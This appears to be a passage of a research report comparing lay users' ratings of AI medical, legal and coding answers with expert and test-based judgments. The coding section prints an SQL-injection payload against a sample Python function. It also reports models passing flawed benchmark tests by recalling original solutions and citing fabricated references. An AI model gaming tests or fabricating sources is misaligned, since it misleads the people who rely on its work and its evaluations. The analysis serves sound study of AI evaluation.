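The physicians' verdicts may also be unreliable, because all four knew that they were rating AI answers. Shekar and colleagues asked three of them to rate the doctors' replies too, and these three scored the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. Some "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label, which would make the laypeople less gullible than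 they seem. An answer also got that label if most of the physicians chose "maybe", so a "low accuracy" answer wasn't necessarily wrong.

### AMIE, actors and specialists

Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, has been rated from both the patient's and the doctor's perspective since its first study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024). In that study, 20 actors played 149 patients, each of whom consulted AMIE and a primary care doctor by text chat, in random order. The actors didn't know which was which, and they rated AMIE significantly higher on 24 of 26 measures. Specialists, who could see the correct diagnosis for each case, also rated AMIE higher overall and found its lists of possible diagnoses more accurate.

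This agreement between the actors and the specialists is weaker evidence for the reliability of lay ratings than it seems. The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, so they knew a good deal more about medicine than most patients. AMIE may also have been better than the doctors at both manner and diagnosis, in which case an actor who noticed only manner would still have agreed with the specialists about which was better. A harder test would be to check whether the actors rated AMIE lower in consultations where it missed the diagnosis.

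Doctors may also have been at a disadvantage in a text chat. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) later compared AMIE with doctors by video. On a scale from 0 to 1, actors gave AMIE 0.89 for politeness and the doctors 0.88, and both got 0.87 for listening. But AMIE scored 0.91 for assessing the patient's condition, compared with 0.81 for the doctors, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

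The actors may have recognized better medicine, or an interview that sounded thorough may have impressed them. Their ratings suggest that they could, to some extent, judge AMIE's manner separately from its assessment of the condition. They rated the video version higher than the text version for putting them at ease (0.84 against 0.76), but rated the two about equally for assessing the condition.

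### What people decided after using a chatbot

Patients, unlike actors working from a script, have to decide for themselves what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is a randomized study of 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read about a medical problem as if it were their own, then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search.

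When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

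Part of the loss occurred before there was an answer to rate. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two users described the same brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The first user got a calm, plausible answer and had no way of knowing that mentioning the sudden onset would have changed it.

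Users lost more correct answers when they chose among the chatbot's suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. If all of these came from the chatbot, users were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct suggestion as a wrong one. Keeping a suggestion is a kind of preference rating, and here it indicated very little about accuracy.

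Participants who had used GPT-4o were significantly more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing what to do and worse at identifying the problem. Users of the other two models showed no such difference. A developer who relied on these recommendations would have concluded that GPT-4o was helping people. Participants' confidence in their own decisions was a slightly better guide to how well they had done, since it tended to be higher when they were right.

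Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A newer model that asked about the onset of a headache might avoid some of these failures. The researchers doubt that better test scores will be enough, since scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Tests that used simulated patients instead of human participants didn't predict the results well either.

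### Experts' verdicts on difficult questions

HealthDay (2026) describes an audit in *BMJ Open* in which Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

The audit found that half of the chatbots' answers were bad, but the rate for ordinary medical questions is probably lower. The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation and, as Patient Safety Learning (2026) explains, wrote questions meant to push the chatbots toward misinformation or harmful advice. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary question gets a bad answer. The models are also old now. PsyPost lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. Most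 were only a few months old when the audit took place in February 2025, but ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022.

The audit can't rank the chatbots either. The New Daily (2026) names Grok as the worst, with 58% of its answers problematic, but each chatbot answered only 50 questions, so that figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The audit had no lay raters, so it doesn't show how many of the problematic answers a patient would have liked. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 requests, so a patient asking the same questions would nearly always have got an answer, and would have had to notice any problems without help.

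Newer models did better on a narrower subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist cartilage injury. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study found no such statements from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no potentially harmful advice from any of the four. However, each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and a model that makes a mistake in one answer out of ten would still get all 11 right about 31% of the time.

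Some newer models still cite papers that don't exist, which people without medical training can discover by searching for the titles. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

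### How far doctors agree

These studies treat clinicians' judgments as the standard, so it matters how often clinicians agree. The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors decide whether an AI answer meets a written criterion, such as recommending emergency care in an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 doctors. Usually two doctors judged each case, and doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

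The doctors' agreement is weaker than it sounds, because they ticked "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree in about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, evidently calculated differently, both between pairs of doctors and between an AI grader and a doctor. Matching the doctors' level of agreement is therefore a rather low standard for an AI grader.

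Differences in how strict the doctors were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the disagreement rate. Most of the variation, 81.8%, could not be attributed to particular doctors or criteria. Some of it may come from individual doctors judging inconsistently, but the data cannot show this because no doctor judged the same case twice. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw a slide with borderline abnormalities a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

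In HealthBench, doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information, and on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. Perhaps doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is weak. Consistent with this, criteria about hedging caused the least disagreement of any group (19%), and criteria about asking for more context caused the most (30%).

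For the lithium question, this suggests telling the clinician the man's dose, his kidney function and what else he takes. The benefit would be limited, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. More specific criteria, such as "warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels", might also help because they require less judgment. HealthBench's general criteria often require the rater to judge what is appropriate, and doctors disagreed slightly more about criteria of this kind.

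Doctors can agree on a rating and all be wrong. If most of them had learned the same outdated rule about a drug, they could mark a correct answer as wrong. Shared errors like this are less likely for common drug interactions than for treatments that doctors believe in but nobody has tested properly.

### Following real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an independent standard by testing AMIE on real patients at a Boston clinic. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their doctor received the transcript. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis.

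Patients reported high satisfaction with AMIE. Among the 98 who also saw their doctor, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the diagnoses or in the safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. Patients couldn't have noticed this difference because the researchers never showed them AMIE's plans.

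The final diagnosis was not entirely independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed it, so it rested on clinical judgment, often that of a doctor who might have read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases, though it was also high when a test had confirmed the diagnosis. This may be because colds and sprains are easier to diagnose without tests, but some doctors may also have adopted AMIE's suggestions.

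Even with a perfect standard for accuracy, the study could hardly have shown whether patients were more satisfied when AMIE was more accurate. AMIE's list missed the final diagnosis for only ten patients, too few to compare with the other 88. Patients also filled in the satisfaction survey right after the chat, when a supervising physician had already talked to them and corrected any errors, but before they knew how their illness would turn out.

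Brodeur and colleagues designed their study to test safety and feasibility, and it had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier. A trial that could show this would need far more patients than a trial of satisfaction, which helps explain why researchers measure satisfaction more often. Suppose 2% of patients suffer a serious complication and a chatbot would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 patients per group. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation in satisfaction, they would need about 63 per group.

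A large trial could answer both questions by recording each patient's rating before the outcome was known and then checking whether higher ratings went with fewer complications. It would have to compare patients who were equally ill at the start, or it would have the same problem as the studies of satisfaction and mortality in ordinary health care.

### The lithium choice again

One question in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues resembles the lithium question. Somebody asked whether medical marijuana interacts badly with two blood pressure drugs in an elderly person with a pacemaker. The doctor corrected the questioner's description of pacemakers, then said that no trial data existed and that there was no reason to think the combination was healthy. GPT-3 said that research was limited, that marijuana can interact with other medicines, and that the person should consult a healthcare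 provider. Both the doctor and GPT-3 acknowledged the lack of evidence and advised caution, so a patient's preference between their replies would mostly be about tone, which the patient is entitled to judge.

The man with the sore back is choosing between answers that disagree about whether ibuprofen is safe for him. His vote for the reassuring one shows that he preferred it and perhaps that he would follow it. Given the results on keeping and discarding a chatbot's suggestions, his vote is very weak evidence that the drug is safe. If 80 out of 100 people vote the same way, the company has learned that this mistake appeals to people and has reason to look for it in other answers.

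A company can still make good use of patients' preferences if a pharmacist checks the answers first. It could write several versions of the correct advice. One might open by explaining what happens in the kidneys, and another might open with "don't take ibuprofen yet" and suggest a painkiller to ask the pharmacist about. Since every version would be safe, patients could choose the one they find clearest. The company could then ask them what they would take for the pain.

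## Ratings of legal advice from lawyers and from AI

Legal advice can rarely be checked with anything like the blood test that shows whether a patient's lithium level is safe. Whether a client wins also depends on the facts, the other side's lawyer and the judge, so the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. Some mistakes stay hidden for years. A badly drafted will causes no trouble until the client dies, and a gap in a contract may never matter if nobody sues.

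Clients also can't know what would have happened if their lawyer had argued differently. Sherr's *Bringing the Good News from Ghent to Aix* describes a Scottish pilot scheme in which publicly employed defenders entered guilty pleas earlier than private lawyers did. For about 7% of the defenders' clients, the prosecution might have dropped the case later if they hadn't pleaded guilty. Because an early plea ended the case, no client could find out whether he was one of them. Clients directed to a public defender by the scheme also gave lower ratings than clients who had chosen the same office, probably in part because they resented having no choice.

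### Client satisfaction and peer review

Some of the best evidence on how clients' opinions compare with expert review comes from legal aid, which funds legal help for people on low incomes. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003), in *Contesting Professionalism*, studied 143 organizations in England and Wales that advised on problems such as debt, housing and employment. One group of 100 consisted almost entirely of solicitors' firms, and the other 43 were nonprofit agencies whose advisers were mostly not lawyers.

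The researchers sent a questionnaire to 3,052 clients and got 867 usable replies. They asked mainly about things clients could reasonably assess, such as whether the adviser had listened and had enough time for them. Separately, seven experienced solicitors read closed case files and marked the work on a five-point scale, with "threshold competence" in the middle. A second reviewer marked about a quarter of the files again to check consistency.

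| | Solicitors | Nonlawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who rated the service excellent or very good | 70% | 76% |
| Clients who rated it poor or very poor | 13% | 8% |
| Files that reviewers marked above threshold competence | 24% | 41% |
| Files that reviewers marked below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |

Clients and reviewers both favored the nonlawyers. With only two groups, two unrelated measures would be higher for the same group half the time. The difference in client satisfaction was also small, and only borderline significant after adjustment for factors such as the type of case (*p* = 0.064). The reviewers' preference was much clearer. They could tell from the letters in a file who had written them, but all seven reviewers were solicitors, so loyalty to their own profession can't explain the result. The nonlawyers also took longer and cost about twice as much per case.

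The table suggests that many clients didn't notice substandard work. Suppose its percentages applied to the same clients. Even if every dissatisfied client had received substandard work, about half of the solicitors' clients with substandard work (12 out of 25) and about two-thirds of the nonlawyers' (17 out of 25) would still have rated the service fair or better. This calculation is rough because only 28% of clients answered the survey and the reviewers concentrated on larger providers.

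Clients did respond to things they could see. In Sherr's account of the same study, 59% of clients who gained financially rated the service excellent, compared with 43% of those who didn't. A financial gain is some evidence of good work, but it also depends on the strength of the case. Satisfaction depended most on having a single adviser throughout, and failing to tell clients how long the case would probably take also had a major effect.

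### Praise for wrong advice

Researchers can compare a client's opinion with an expert's more directly if both judge the same conversation. In *An Anatomy of Access* (Moorhead and Sherr, 2002), trained people posing as clients approached 294 legal aid providers with problems outside the provider's specialty. Most providers sent them elsewhere, but some gave advice. The "clients" thought the adviser had dealt with the whole problem in 43% of the 51 conversations that ended in advice alone. Expert reviewers read reports of 50 such conversations and judged the advice at least adequate in accuracy and completeness in only 30%. They thought 40% of the recommended plans would probably damage the client's interests.

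One of these clients praised an agency for its "respect, empathy and professionalism". The reviewer found that the adviser knew some law but had given the wrong advice. This was possibly more harmful than obvious ignorance, because the client would probably not go elsewhere. In another case, an adviser read the rules on special educational needs aloud from a file. The client found this confusing, but the reviewer was broadly satisfied with the content.

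Moorhead and Sherr chose problems outside the advisers' specialties, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary legal advice. The reviewers also knew only what the clients had reported, so they may have blamed an adviser for something the client had misunderstood. But clients and reviewers also disagreed in the larger legal aid study, in which undercover clients visited providers. One client found an employment law adviser helpful and reassuring, while the reviewer called the advice "a good example of touchy feely advice".

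### How people choose and judge lawyers

Melville, Stephen and colleagues (2012), in *He did everything he possibly could for me…*, note that most people need a lawyer only once or twice in their lives and rarely compare firms before choosing one. They interviewed 30 people who had made medical malpractice claims through one English law firm and compared their accounts with the firm's files. Most said they had asked friends or family or searched online, but according to the files, only five had come through a friend or relative. Another firm had referred 14, nine of them under a scheme that paid the referring firm a fee.

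Fourteen of the 30 had dropped their claims on their lawyer's advice, so they never learned what a court would have decided. The paper's title praises a lawyer for doing everything possible, but a client can't know whether a lawyer has done that. Melville and colleagues conclude that lawyers are very good at directing clients' dissatisfaction toward other people in the system. The firm helped select the interviewees and was reluctant to include some unhappy clients, so the sample was probably too favorable. Still, the explanation fits a 2011 survey cited in the paper, in which people were very satisfied with their own lawyer but fewer than half trusted the profession to tell the truth.

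Legal aid authorities now rely on peer review. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Process Document v.8* reports more than 6,600 reviews in England and Wales since 2005 and calls the process the best available measure of quality. A provider can fail a review without having given wrong advice. About 10% of providers in Scotland fail a routine review, and the failings are mostly administrative, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Monitoring quality to raise standards of legal practice*. The university helped design the system and has an interest in its success.

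Peer reviewers also have trouble when information is missing from the file. Sherr and Paterson's *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance* describes a Scottish pilot in which one reviewer failed considerably more files than the other, partly because they had set different pass marks. When a file didn't show whether the lawyer had dealt with a point, one reviewer always answered "can't say", while the other would overlook the gap if nothing seemed to depend on it. The organizers resolved these differences by agreeing on common rules.

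### Lay preferences for AI advice

Schneiders and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed laypeople legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. In two experiments, participants who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. In a third, participants identified the source better than chance, though far from perfectly.

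A person can recognize that a machine wrote a text without recognizing that its advice is wrong. They may like the AI's style, or dislike it and still find the advice convincing. The experiments therefore show which advice people would act on, but not whether acting on it would help them.

The ratings also can't show why people preferred the model's advice. Schneiders and colleagues didn't equalize the length or complexity of the texts, because limits would have changed what the lawyers and the model normally write. This was reasonable for a study of realistic advice, but it means wording could explain much of the preference. The researchers warn that decisive wording may lead clients to rely on invented facts. In real life, speed would also attract clients, since the model answered almost at once and the lawyers often took days or weeks.

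### A tenant facing eviction

One of Moorhead and Sherr's scenarios can also be used to test AI answers. A single mother has a six-month tenancy and is three months behind with the rent because the council hasn't decided her claim for housing benefit. Her landlord phones to say he wants her out and mentions the weekend. Suppose she asks two chatbots how much notice he has to give and whether he can put her on the street.

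The first answer says that the landlord needs a court order. It cites a provision of the Housing Act 1988 that lets a judge decide whether to evict a tenant for unpaid rent, and assures her that the judge will be sympathetic because the delay isn't her fault. The second also says that he needs a court order, but warns that the judge will have to evict her if he gives the correct notice and she still owes more than two months' rent. It tells her to hold the council to its legal deadline for deciding her claim, not to move out voluntarily, and to call the police or the council if the landlord tries to force her out.

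Under the English law of 2002, the second answer was right. The tenant may well prefer the first, even if she checks it. She can confirm that the Act exists, that the provision says what the chatbot claims, and that the chatbot has understood her situation. But she would miss the mistake unless she knew that the landlord could rely on a different provision in the same list, which gave the judge no discretion. She is also unlikely to notice that the first answer doesn't warn her that the council could treat her as intentionally homeless if she moves out.

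Human advisers made similar mistakes. In 34 conversations about this scenario, 33 advisers correctly said the landlord needed a court order, but only four definitely explained the consequences of leaving voluntarily. Some wrongly suggested a judge could consider the benefit delay. A rater who checked only the point about the court order would have approved nearly all of this advice.

The undercover clients could report these omissions because the researchers asked them about each point by name. For each point, they were unsure in at most 18% of cases. A layperson with a checklist written by a lawyer can therefore usually tell whether an answer covers a subject, but would generally need a lawyer to tell whether the answer is right.

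### Invented cases and real ones

Citations look like the easiest part of a legal answer to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The other side couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. A layperson could have found the problem by searching for the case names.

Companies that sell legal research software have tried to prevent such inventions by having the model retrieve real documents before it answers. Some advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model without their databases. These rates are probably out of date, because the tools have had more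 than two years to improve.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or if it claimed that a source supported a statement when the source didn't. The second kind of error can involve a real case. For example, the case may concern a different legal question, or the cited passage may describe an argument that the court went on to reject. A layperson who searched for the case's name would find that it exists, and might then trust the answer more.

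Retrieval may therefore leave raters with the mistakes that are hardest for them to catch. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers have a bad citation, of which 20 cite invented cases and ten cite real cases that don't support the claim. A rater who only checks that cases exist will catch two-thirds of the bad answers. If better software corrects 18 of the answers with invented cases and none of the others, she will catch only two of the remaining 12. Her approval would still be more trustworthy than before, because ten of the 98 answers she approves would be bad, compared with ten of 80, but her check would contribute much less to it.

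### Lawyers' verdicts on AI work

Lawyers can judge whether a case supports a claim if they read the case, but some kinds of work require this less often. An expert can assess much of a draft by reading it, whereas the quality of legal research depends largely on sources outside the answer. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared several older models with human experts on five kinds of task. The models generally did as well as the experts or better on several language-based tasks, such as drafting documents and identifying the legal issues in a set of facts.

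In a newer and larger test, *Thomson* (2026), 35 attorney editors compared pairs of answers from different AI systems without knowing which system had written which answer. The answers responded to 3,035 requests, 2,009 of them legal, and most of the legal requests involved research or questions about the law. The editors considered legal soundness, completeness and relevance, then recorded an overall preference or none. Asking about completeness should help editors notice omissions like the one in the tenant's first answer.

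The editors chose between two answers, so the one they preferred could still be wrong about the law. The developer also ran the comparison on its own system.

The evidence so far isn't encouraging for replacing lawyers with cheaper AI raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) used an exam for prospective members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Several models wrote answers, and both the human examining committee and GPT-4o marked them. GPT-4o's marks were similar to the committee's for style and language but very different for substance. It was especially generous about the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and it barely distinguished much better answers from much worse ones.

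This result is more surprising because GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis to refer to. Correct references had greatly improved its judgments in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, but most of those questions were about finance and had definite answers. A long legal argument can reach the right conclusion for a bad reason, or depart defensibly from the reference analysis, so comparing the two takes legal judgment. This was a single exam with an old AI judge, and a newer one may do better. A developer who wants to use one would have to check its marks for substance against lawyers' marks, because agreement on style was good even in this test.

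## Ratings of AI-written code

Code is easier to check than medical or legal advice because a programmer can run it and learn something about its quality within seconds. But running it usually doesn't show whether it is secure, can handle unusual inputs, or can be changed later by someone else.

### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a school administrator asks a chatbot for a Python function that takes a list of students' names, looks them up in the school's database and returns their average age. The chatbot writes this:

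```python
def average_age(db, names):
    total = 0
    for name in names:
        query = "SELECT age FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
        total += db.execute(query).fetchone()[0]
    return total / len(names)
```

She tries it with Ana, who is 14, and then with Ana and Ben, who is 16. Both results are right, and she presses the thumbs-up. The table also shows three inputs she didn't try.

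| Names | Result |
|---|---|
| Ana | 14 |
| Ana, Ben | 15 |
| None (an empty list) | Crash, because the function divides by zero |
| O'Brien | Crash, because the apostrophe ends the name too early |
| `x' UNION SELECT salary FROM staff WHERE name = 'Smith` | Mr. Smith's salary |

The last input is an SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters part of a database command where the program expects ordinary data. The function pastes the name into its own command, so the database runs the attacker's part too. Programmers prevent this by sending the name separately from the command, which takes no more lines of code. The safe and unsafe versions return the same results for Ana and Ben.

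The administrator will probably discover the two crashes in ordinary use. She may never learn of the leak, which produces no error message, so it is closer to a credence quality. More tests with typical names wouldn't help her find it. Even with random inputs, a hundred tests would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a thousand. An attacker can also deliberately choose an input that triggers the leak.

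### Insecure code and confidence

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks that involved security. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. On four of the tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often than people without it, and on the fifth there was no clear difference.

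One task was to add a name and an age to a table of students. Of the people with the assistant, 36% wrote code that was vulnerable to SQL injection. The paper reports 7% for those without it and calls the difference significant, but its table of results implies 21%, or three people out of 14. If the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all five tasks, after adjustment for experience, the assistant's effect on security just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056).

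On every task, people with the assistant were more confident, on average, that their answers were secure than people without it. Within the assistant group, people who had written insecure code trusted the assistant more than people who had written secure code. On a task about restricting access to files, their average trust scores were 4.0 and 1.5 respectively. A developer who used these scores to rate the assistant's code would have ranked the insecure code above the secure code.

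Some participants did test their code. One received an insecure function for signing messages, added a missing line so that it would run, wrote some tests and submitted it when it passed. The tests checked whether the function worked but not whether it was secure.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C code with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. It also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. Newer models presumably write safer code, but a user who doesn't know how to look for security flaws still has to judge the code by whether it runs and how professional it looks.

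### Perceived and measured productivity

Programmers also rate assistants by how much they seem to help. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested whether such ratings match productivity. They had 243 programmers, mostly students, solve short problems for 35 minutes, either alone or with one of several models. The main comparison here is between two versions of CodeLlama, a larger and a smaller one:

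| Measure | Smaller CodeLlama | Larger CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task, compared with no AI | +10 seconds | −64 seconds |
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

People worked faster with the larger model but seem to have liked it less. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply instead of five, and its autocomplete suggestions were often irrelevant or in the wrong programming language. Users could reasonably dislike the wait, but it didn't significantly affect their performance.

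With only 25 to 35 people per condition, several of these differences, including the one in acceptance, could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 saved slightly more time than the larger CodeLlama and was also better liked than either version, so preferences weren't always misleading. Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. The larger CodeLlama did better on this measure than the smaller one, consistent with the time it saved. But the check only catches problems that programmers notice within a minute, and the administrator would have kept the unsafe database query for much longer.

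Experienced programmers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or prohibited for each task. They predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards estimated a reduction of 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

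This mistake is understandable because a developer does each task only once, so she can't compare her time with AI to how long the same task would have taken without it.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup could be much larger, because some developers who no longer wanted to work without AI stayed out of the experiment or withheld some of their tasks. It still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

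Even an accurate estimate of speed can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. If a researcher spends ten minutes on a dashboard that would have taken five hours by hand, she has worked 30 times as fast, but the dashboard may be worth only half an hour of her time.

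*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a software company's records instead of self-reports to count the pull requests, or proposed code changes, of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Its main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by the end of the period. The gain from starting to use AI was 44% in newer parts of the company's code, but a statistically insignificant 12% in parts from before 2022. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects. However, developers chose when to start using AI, and a count of changes doesn't measure their value.

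### Users, tests and maintainers

The same piece of code can be evaluated by user ratings, automatic tests or a maintainer's review. The administrator liked her function, and it passed her two tests, but a maintainer of the school's software would probably reject it after seeing how it builds the database query. Maintainers decide which changes to accept and have to deal with the consequences, so they have reason to consider more than whether the code works today.

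METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' reviews of AI-written code with test results. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system proposes a change, which counts as correct if it passes tests for the fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one.

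Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. To make this adjustment, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so it would report a 34% approval rate as 50%.

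Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. Such judgments are partly a matter of taste, but a maintainer's taste matters because the maintainer may have to edit the code later. Maintainers' decisions also can't be treated as the correct answers, because they accepted only 68% of the changes that earlier reviewers had accepted.

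The models had only one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### Flawed tests

Tests can accept wrong code or reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, each reviewed by at least six engineers. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, so this rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

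Most of the flaws could make correct code fail the tests. For one problem, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. For another, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked fixes for three.

A model can sometimes pass such tests because it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description didn't. The project had introduced that setting in a later version.

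Code that fails a flawed test can still be wrong. METR's maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of those problems. METR's sample was small, and the two studies looked at different problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 27.4% broken, and a review by experienced engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

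The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Some tests were also weak enough for incomplete solutions to pass.

Weak tests are harder to notice than unfair ones because developers usually have more reason to investigate when correct code fails than when incomplete code passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researchers. Weak tests can also cause harm when developers use them as training rewards, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

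### More code than reviewers can read

A maintainer's judgment helps only if the maintainer has time to read the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling the number of accepted changes per engineer. By April 2026, the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

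| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes without human review grew more than their share did. If the share rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number without review grew about ninefold. About half of all changes, both before and after, received only an approval without comment. These approvals look the same in the record whether the reviewer read the code carefully or only glanced at it.

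Reviewers were still paying attention, however. After the goal was set, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

The company's usual signs of quality barely moved. The share of changes that developers accepted fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined a little. The acceptance rate is weak evidence, because reviewers may have become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after the code is in use, but they depend on somebody noticing the fault:

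share reverted = share with a serious fault × share of those faults that somebody finds and undoes

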